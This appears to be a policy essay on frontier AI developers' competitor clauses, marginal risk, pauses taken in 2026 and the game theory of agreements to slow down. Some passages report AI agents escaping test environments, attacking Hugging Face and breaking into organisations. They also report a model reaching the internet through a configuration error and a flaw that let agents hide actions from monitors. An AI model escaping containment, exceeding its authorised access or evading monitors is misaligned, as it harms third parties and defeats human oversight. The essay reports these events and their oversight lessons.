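| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

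The first promise resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong and colleagues' model when everyone's capabilities are public, because in both cases the size of a developer's lead limits its precautions. The other two promises follow the upward matching rule.

None of these scenarios covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards. The pressure to cut corners is greatest in such a race, and Appendix A contains no promise that Anthropic would delay then.

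This case is also quite likely. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close. The second scenario is demanding too. If three competitors had highly capable models and each had an 80% chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance of all three succeeding would be only 51%, even before allowing for the difficulty of getting evidence.

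Anthropic calls these commitments high-level and limited. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A note added in version 3.1, in April 2026, makes clear that Anthropic may do so but doesn't require it to.

The appendix may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic said in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

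These statements are compatible, but it isn't clear how Appendix A applies to them. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, whereas the November decision was about the company's overall progress. If Anthropic expects to have such a model very soon, half of the first condition holds, and Anthropic would need to say whether it has a significant lead. The filing said only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic was also considering changing the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

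### Marginal risk

All these clauses rely on the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already create. Suppose B has released a model that will help anyone make a weapon, and A has an equally capable model with safeguards. A criminal who can't get help from A's model will use B's, so removing A's safeguards adds very little risk.

But suppose A removes its safeguards. If B later considers adding its own, it will find that they would prevent very little harm, because A's model is now unguarded too. Both developers' analyses are correct, but acting on them leaves both models dangerous. Marginal risk is therefore a poor way to judge an industry in which everyone uses it, even though it is a sensible way to judge one decision.

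The same thing happens if each model adds its own danger. If ten developers each have a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%. Removing any one model would lower it only to about 17%, so each developer can make the same excuse as Glover's bandits, that its own contribution is small.

Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks from its models even if it thinks they add little to the total risk. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it has to explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

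The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve these decisions. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. The extra approval makes it harder to use marginal risk as an excuse, but it doesn't set a level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop.

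### How other developers write the clause

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also allowed for competitors in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI included an explicit escape clause, Google DeepMind made a general reservation, and Meta built a comparison with competitors into its definition of risk. The table compares these texts with Anthropic's rules for marginal risk in version 3.4.

| Developer | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | What it must disclose |
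|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that lowering safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | That it has made the change, and information showing that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's |
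| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other relevant organisations don't adopt similar protections | None specified | Google's own governance bodies | Nothing specific to this clause |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Existing tools already make the same harm possible, so its model doesn't "uniquely" enable it | An assessment of what the model adds to existing tools | Meta's senior decision-makers | Nothing specific to this comparison |
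| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The industry-wide risk is high, and marginal risk is part of the reason to go ahead | A comparison with relevant competitors' capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if it plays a major role | The comparison, the benefits and its advocacy, with possible redactions |

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is the most useful detail in the table. If every developer followed it and judged the others' safeguards correctly, nobody could be the first to lower their safeguards, because a developer could do so only if a rival's were already weaker. But a developer without such a rule could still go first, and the others could then lower their safeguards to almost the same level, because OpenAI's clause sets a minimum relative to one competitor rather than a fixed one.

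Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to trigger, because there will nearly always be some relevant organisation without similar protections, and the clause sets no minimum for the number of such organisations or the size of the difference. Meta's comparison is harder for outsiders to notice, because a capability that becomes widely available may stop counting towards the threshold. Meta could then release a model without publicly lowering any safeguard.

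### The case for a looser promise

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, it also published an assessment of the earlier policy. It reported that the policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, including the filters against weapons misuse that it activated in May 2025. It also reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that lawmakers had written some of the policy's ideas into law.

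Anthropic had expected its thresholds to give clearer warnings than they did. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but evidence this uncertain was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

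The other problems were that the US government was moving slowly on safety and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND has said that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is not currently possible. Anthropic says it could have made its future requirements easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

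Holden Karnofsky's doubts about unilateral pauses also support the change. If nobody can specify in advance when pausing alone would be wise, a company that promises to do so may later have to choose between breaking its word and doing something it thinks is harmful. Changing a promise openly before it applies is more honest than keeping it and looking for a way around it.

This defence also counts against Appendix A. If capability thresholds are too ambiguous to trigger a pause, they are also too ambiguous to trigger a conditional delay. The delay depends on competitors' capabilities and safeguards as well, which Anthropic knows less about than its own. The case for removing the old promise is stronger than the case for replacing it with this one.

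### Trust and broken expectations

If a developer rewrites a promise before it becomes hard to keep, rivals have little reason to trust the next one. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among the company's decisions that he thought conflicted with its image. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), quotes him as saying that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

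Amodei replied by listing choices that had put the company at a disadvantage, including strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model and support for California's transparency law. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, agreed that the disadvantages were substantial. He still finds Anthropic deeply disappointing at times, and thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the choice.

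Both sides have a point, partly because they are discussing different things. Anthropic's sacrifices are decent evidence that it cares about safety but weaker evidence that it will keep a written promise, since a company can make each of those sacrifices without having promised anything. A rival deciding whether to hold back needs to predict what Anthropic will do next year, and it can't infer which sacrifices Anthropic will make from a general willingness to make them.

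Amodei also gives a broader assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice and then stop. The promise is also difficult for anyone else to enforce, because it depends on the developer's own belief.

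Other companies may also lower their commitments. If Anthropic's first policy encouraged its competitors to write similar ones, a looser policy could encourage them to loosen theirs. Amodei says hiring helps good practices spread. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This probably works less well for a promise whose conditions have never been met than for a working safeguard, which a recruit can easily point to.

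It is too early to blame version 3 for weaker policies at other developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself had already made allowances for competitors in their policies in 2025. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic gave up its chance to show that a developer could keep a stricter policy than its competitors.

### Who grades the promise?

Anthropic now lists some of its safety goals as public targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company says these aren't hard commitments. It grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

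Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) give an example. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. It then moved the goal from its current list to a public archive.

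This may be a real success, and a specific target with a date is much better than a vague promise to improve. But Anthropic set the target, chose the comparison and judged the result. The company could easily have an outsider check the comparison before declaring success.

Outsiders have a role in the wider policy. About once a year, Anthropic has a third party check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. At least one external reviewer must assess any heavily redacted risk report that covers highly capable models. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. These safeguards are useful, but the external review is compulsory only once Anthropic, the Trust or the board has made certain judgements, such as that a model is highly capable.

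Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, alongside its main policy. A developer that promises to match its rivals' safeguards might therefore accept a rival's polished report as proof of good safeguards, or reject an honest one to avoid having to match the safeguards it describes.

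### Signs that a clause is failing

An early sign is a developer approaching a threshold without saying clearly whether it has crossed it. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report.

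This doesn't show that Anthropic hid that it had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't by then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives METR's later estimate as roughly a doubling, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interpreted the evidence to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. With a range that wide, no measurement can settle whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold of 2, so the policy needs to specify what happens when the answer is unclear.

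A developer may also keep redefining a threshold as it gets closer to meeting it, so revisions are worth checking. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. The change is defensible, but a developer that revises a threshold should also publish whether its current models would have crossed the old one.

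If competitors are supposed to respond to each other's thresholds, a developer should also announce a crossing where they can easily find it. Zinner found the November decision in a prospectus for investors, and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

A clause is also weak if a developer describes its rivals' safeguards without giving evidence. Even if it is true, "Our competitors are less careful" can be useless to a board deciding whether to lower a safeguard. The developer should name the competitor, the model and the missing safeguard, say how it knows, and give the competitor a chance to correct the claim. Otherwise, every developer can use underestimates of its rivals' safeguards, like those in the matching example, as an excuse to cut its own.

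Some evidence will have to stay private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what is driving Anthropic's speedup would help others go faster. He also promises a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

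His concern is reasonable, since a matching promise shouldn't require a developer to teach its rivals how to race. But acting on it means rivals can't verify the condition themselves and have to trust METR. Outside reviewers could publish a simple verdict on each condition (met, not met or unclear) without revealing the methods behind it.

The clearest sign that a commitment of this kind has failed is a condition that can never plausibly be met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) argues that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival never would. A developer can test its own clause by trying to describe a realistic situation, with real companies and obtainable evidence, in which the clause would make it delay a model it wanted to release. If it can't, the clause has no effect.

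A better clause would start with minimum safeguards that the developer keeps whatever its rivals do. The developer could also keep its stricter safeguards unless an outside reviewer confirmed that a named rival had released a comparable system without them. If that happened, the developer would publish the reason, lower only the safeguards that no longer helped, and restore them after six months unless the reviewer confirmed the problem again. The time limit matters because an exception with no end date can become the standard that other developers match.

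## Slowing down alone

Frontier developers often say that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to rivals that don't. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some training or a release without any promise that the others would do the same. Those decisions are a partial test of the claim.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI worked out about a week later that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic soon disclosed break-ins by its models too.

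### What each developer held back

| Date (2026) | Developer | What it held back | Reason | Other developers' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos, for about four months | Danger of misuse, especially for hacking | Meta's Muse Spark (8 April) |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The July incident, and signs that its Astra model might be a dangerous hacker | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
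| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To check safeguards and gather evidence of alignment | Grok 4.6, an experimental DeepSeek V4 Flash (21 August) |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Security, after its models broke into three organisations | The same August releases |
| Disclosed 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
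| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training gained limited internet access | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Gemini 4 Argon (announced 30 September) |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | More Gemini 4 models (from mid-October), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
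| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) on the latest models it meant to deploy, but continued smaller training runs. Right after the July incident, it had also stopped research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and it checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

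Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. The choice wasn't entirely free, because OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had dropped its own pause commitment in February. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the big run on 28 August.

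The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped nearly all work with its most capable models after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training without internet access. A few days before the restart, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

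*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's August measures. Unlike those measures, Anthropic's later delay did not follow an incident, Amodei writes in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide. It also held back the general release of some newer models until it got better at detecting misuse.

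Less is public about Meta's delay. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

### Did they lose their place?

Between August 2025 and September 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose at about 15 points a year. By a rough calculation, a developer that stopped completely while its rivals kept that pace would fall behind by about half a point in two weeks, just under 2 points in six weeks and 5 points in four months.

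OpenAI led Anthropic by 2 points in September, so a leader that stopped for six weeks could lose first place. But if the leader in June had stopped for four months, it would have fallen only to second, still slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The calculation assumes that leads don't accumulate, and a developer could lose more if they do.

OpenAI's position didn't visibly suffer after its August pause. Fortune noted that GPT-6 Astra began rolling out within weeks of the pause, and the model then took first place on Epoch's index. But Altman had said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Astra's score is therefore weak evidence of how the pause affected OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that its tighter security had caused great cost and delay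 to frontier research.

Revenue figures have a similar problem. Liu reports that OpenAI had $6.7 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the three months to June, while Anthropic had more than $11.5 billion in revenue. Before it paused, OpenAI was already behind and some of its investors were disappointed. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, later put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September, up from a reported $40 billion or more in mid-August. If those figures are right, sales grew quickly through both pauses. But customers keep existing products during a training pause, so any loss of customers would come later, when the next model was late.

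Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best candidate for a real sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was level with OpenAI's best model on Epoch's index, which fits his account. Anthropic's sales still grew very fast, to an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. It seems to have lost some of its lead but kept its market position, though nobody knows how much more it would have sold had it released Mythos.

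Investors didn't punish Anthropic for delaying pretraining. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. This is weak evidence, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. Investors could also have already read about the delay in the company's prospectus on 26 October.

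The share sale itself is more informative. Karnofsky had expected a lone pause to make fundraising easier for Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned them that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, but it still raised $81 billion in the largest such sale on record. The year's best-known staff departures, Coxon's and Benton's, were protests against the race.

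Developers also have to consider the risks of not slowing down. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and he blames a culture that puts growth and speed first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A two-week pause may hurt a developer less than another summer of such incidents.

### Did rivals follow, wait or speed up?

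A rival can't respond to a pause it hasn't heard of. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only when it was over. The September pause began on the 20th and became public around the 25th, so Anthropic wasn't exploiting the news when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th, but a launch that size takes much longer than five days to prepare.

Google kept releasing models after it became known that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them leads an index of coding agents. Google may not have sped up, though, since it could have planned all four releases before OpenAI's decision.

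The summer's incidents led several developers to slow down within a few months of each other, so the close timing doesn't show that they were imitating one another. Anthropic's August measures followed break-ins by its own models, and it would have had good reason to take them even if OpenAI had done nothing.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better candidate for one developer following another, because it came after OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic says no incident prompted it. But Amodei had been calling on the whole industry to slow down since September, and he described Anthropic's new measures as a demonstration of his proposals, so he was trying to lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal of its own, to limit how much smarter than people AI can become. A proposal like that requires a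 much smaller sacrifice from a developer than a pause does.

### Why the evidence is weak

None of the training stops that had ended by December lasted longer than a few weeks, and OpenAI's two best-documented ones lasted 14 and 11 days. Models at the top of Epoch's index typically stay there for about seven weeks, so a pause that short might not change the order even if the theory that developers lose their place by pausing is right. Most of the pauses were also partial. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing during its pretraining delay, which will recover some of the lost time.

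The pauses weren't randomly timed either. A company that has just had a serious incident may gain more from stopping than it would in a normal month, because customers and officials want to see it act. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards weren't only a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but its experience is still weak evidence of what would happen to a developer that stopped when nothing had gone wrong.

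OpenAI and Anthropic could also slow down more easily than most developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and had just had two profitable quarters when Amodei called for a slower pace. A developer in fifth place with four months of cash might not survive the same delay.

Outsiders often can't tell why a company delayed something, or even whether it did. Liu reports that some readers wondered what evidence could verify OpenAI's claim to have secured its systems, and others feared that laboratories would start blaming safety for disappointing training runs. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining.

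PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that Altman had postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, the second delay that summer. A day earlier, the Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model. OpenAI may have needed the tests, or wanted to improve a model that now looked less impressive, or both. It released the model on 5 August.

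### Google and the pause letter of 2023

Google is the most familiar example of a developer losing out by waiting. It showed its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because a large company had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes. After ChatGPT and the "code red", Google announced its Bard chatbot on 6 February 2023, and an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about a space telescope. Reuters reported that Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value in a day. That April, Bloomberg reported that employees who had tested Bard before its launch had urged the company not to release it.

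Google lost the public's attention by being cautious, then lost some of its reputation by hurrying. But it stayed competitive, and was third on Epoch's index in June 2026. A developer considering a pause should worry most about a rival releasing something that changes what customers expect, as ChatGPT did. No rival released such a product during OpenAI's short pauses in 2026, so those pauses don't show what would happen if one did.

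In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable, and governments would impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI that summer.

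Yet no model overtook GPT-4 on Epoch's index for almost a year. This gap doesn't show that the letter worked, because Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, its next major model. Training decisions often take many months to affect the models people can use. For the same reason, the results of Anthropic's delay won't be clear before 2027.

### What to stop

A developer that slows down alone can stop training, release or internal use, and each protects against different dangers.

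Stopping *training* is the strongest measure because it delays the dangerous capability itself. A model that doesn't exist yet can't escape or be stolen. The developer can also use the time to prepare. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If the worry is what agents do while they practise with real tools, stopping some reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in August, may be enough.

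Holding back a *release* protects the public from misuse and is easy for everyone to see. It directly reduces sales, although a developer can limit the loss by releasing a more restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos in June. It doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, such as the July attack, which happened during testing. The developer can also keep using the model to help build the next one, and may widen its lead in private.

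Restricting internal use addresses that last problem. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If it trained four such models a year, the newest one would be off limits for this research for a total of 56 days, or about 15% of the year. This slows the research only modestly because older models remain available, and the new one can still be used for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and doesn't say in its essay who checks those decisions.

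A developer can monitor internal use more closely instead of stopping it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. If all of a developer's computing power went to such activity and grew 2.5-fold a year, like the industry's chip sales, the monitoring would set it back about ten weeks of growth. The real figure is lower because not all computing needs this monitoring. Still, permanent safeguards can delay a developer more than a widely reported two-week pause.

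Good controls also make it easier to stop only the work that has gone wrong. OpenAI now has a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. A developer without such a system may have to shut down everything while it looks for the problem.

### How long to stop

The leading American companies are close together, and Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping for six weeks. If it kept making a third of its normal progress through smaller projects, it would lose only four weeks.

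A short stop sets a developer back the least and suits a problem with a known fix, such as a poorly isolated computer network. It is less suitable for alignment, because two weeks may be enough to find out that a model is deceptive but probably not to learn how to train one that isn't.

An open-ended stop removes the temptation to declare a problem solved because the deadline has come. But staff and investors find it harder to plan around, and a rival that might have matched a two-month delay is unlikely to match one with no end date. Anthropic has chosen a compromise, a stop of at least six weeks with a decision in January about whether to extend it.

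### What to announce

If rivals are in a trust dilemma, some may hold back once they know that others are doing so. This is a reason for a developer to announce a pause before it starts and to say exactly what it is stopping, since "we are slowing down" gives a rival nothing definite to match. But a rival in a prisoner's dilemma may hurry to take advantage.

A developer could keep quiet until the pause is over, as OpenAI mostly did with its two-week pause. Silence keeps competitors from taking advantage of the pause, but also from reciprocating. Keeping quiet becomes harder once a company sells shares to the public, because investors expect to hear about a delay that might affect revenue. The developer may also want to tell its government early. OpenAI told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra.

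The developer should give its original schedule to an independent evaluator before changing the schedule, whatever it tells its rivals. The evaluator could later confirm that the delay was real without publishing research secrets. OpenAI has agreed to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run, so METR would be well placed to check when a run like that stopped and restarted.

### What ends the pause

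Altman's stated reason for intervening is that capabilities have got ahead of safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That is a sensible reason to stop, but it is too vague to determine when to start again. Anthropic's condition, that it must be satisfied with its progress, is too vague in the same way.

A fixed date for ending a pause is clear and easy for outsiders to check, but it is unrelated to whether the problem has been solved. Restarting when a rival pulls ahead protects the developer's position but lets the least careful company decide when the pause ends. A technical test is better if the developer writes it down before the pause begins. OpenAI came fairly close to this in September, when it let its agents attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training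 after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

But OpenAI designed that test and judged the result itself. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood still hadn't verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A developer that wants its rivals to believe in its next pause should have someone outside the company check the repairs before it restarts.

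## Agreeing with rivals to slow down

A developer that slows down alone has no promise that others will follow. Rivals could agree to slow down together, but courts are unlikely to enforce a promise between competitors to hold back their products, so the agreement will last only if each party does better by keeping it than by cheating.

### When an agreement holds without an enforcer

An agreement is harder to keep in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating on a partner that keeps its word. Suppose that in each period a developer gets 5 if it cheats while the other keeps the agreement, 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If they play only once, both race. If they keep playing, each can threaten to race from then on if it catches the other cheating.

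Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with the present one. If a period is a month and *d* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month is worth 9 now. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later period, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if *d* is 0.5 or more.

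If detecting cheating takes four periods, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts. Restraint then holds only if *d*⁴ is at least 0.5, so *d* has to be at least about 0.84.

| Periods until the others detect cheating | Weight the next period needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The punishment can be temporary. At a weight of 0.9, two months of racing are enough to deter cheating if the others catch it after one month, and eight months are enough if they catch it after four. Short punishments are safer when the evidence is unreliable, because a false alarm then suspends the agreement for a few months instead of ending it.

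The weight a developer gives the future depends on its finances as well as its patience, since a company with four months of cash can't give much weight to next year. It also depends on whether the developer expects the agreement to keep mattering. Suppose it would normally give next month a weight of 0.95, but each month might be the last in which the agreement matters. If cheating takes four months to detect, the agreement holds only if each month has less than about an 11% chance of being the last.

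A decisive win is more dangerous still, because a cheater that wins for good escapes punishment. With a weight of 0.9 and a four-month delay in detection, restraint is worth 30 and cheating about 24, so the agreement holds. But if the head start might let the cheater win permanently and collect 5 every month from then on, cheating becomes the better choice once the chance of that passes 24%, or 11% if winning is worth 10 a month. If the others could detect cheating after one month, these thresholds would rise to 44% and 20%, and the head start would also be shorter.

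Askell and colleagues also argue that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. This is a problem for a pact because AI systems are starting to build their successors. The faster that process goes, the more useful an agreement would be, but also the more a party could gain by breaking it.

### Five things that help

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to part of the game above, so we can see how much it would help.

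| Factor | Part of the game | Example | Weight needed if detection takes one period | If it takes four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Upside | Payoff for mutual restraint | Rises from 3 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Low Advantage | Payoff for cheating | Falls from 5 to 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Shared Downside | Payoff for mutual racing | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Low Exposure | Payoff for holding back alone | Any change | 0.50 | 0.84 |
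| High Trust | Belief that the others will reciprocate | Any change | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Exposure and trust don't change the weight needed to keep an agreement going, but they affect whether a developer dares to start one.

Every developer could use better alignment methods, and Amodei thinks researchers can now make good use of the extra time a slowdown would give them. He believes a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. A developer that thinks its own models are already safe enough sees less benefit in slowing down.

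The lead in AI has changed hands every few weeks, so a developer that broke an agreement to slow down might not have gained much from a short head start so far. It would gain more if leads started to grow over time.

**Shared Downside.** The July attack by OpenAI's agents gave every developer a reason to fear the next one, and Amodei asked them all to act as if it had happened to them. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), many staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest models. But the downside is only partly shared, since California sued OpenAI over its incidents and did not sue its rivals.

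A developer that lets evaluators in loses little if its rivals then refuse to do the same. It loses more if it stops a large training run and they don't, particularly if it is short of cash.

**High trust** is probably the weakest factor. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that a plan for an industry self-regulator failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI called the US president. They argued that it would entrench the top three developers. A few weeks later, xAI's head, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

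### Who has proposed what

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches thinks Anthropic will never have to keep this promise.

On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, because those tools don't exist. They are not yet asking anyone to slow down.

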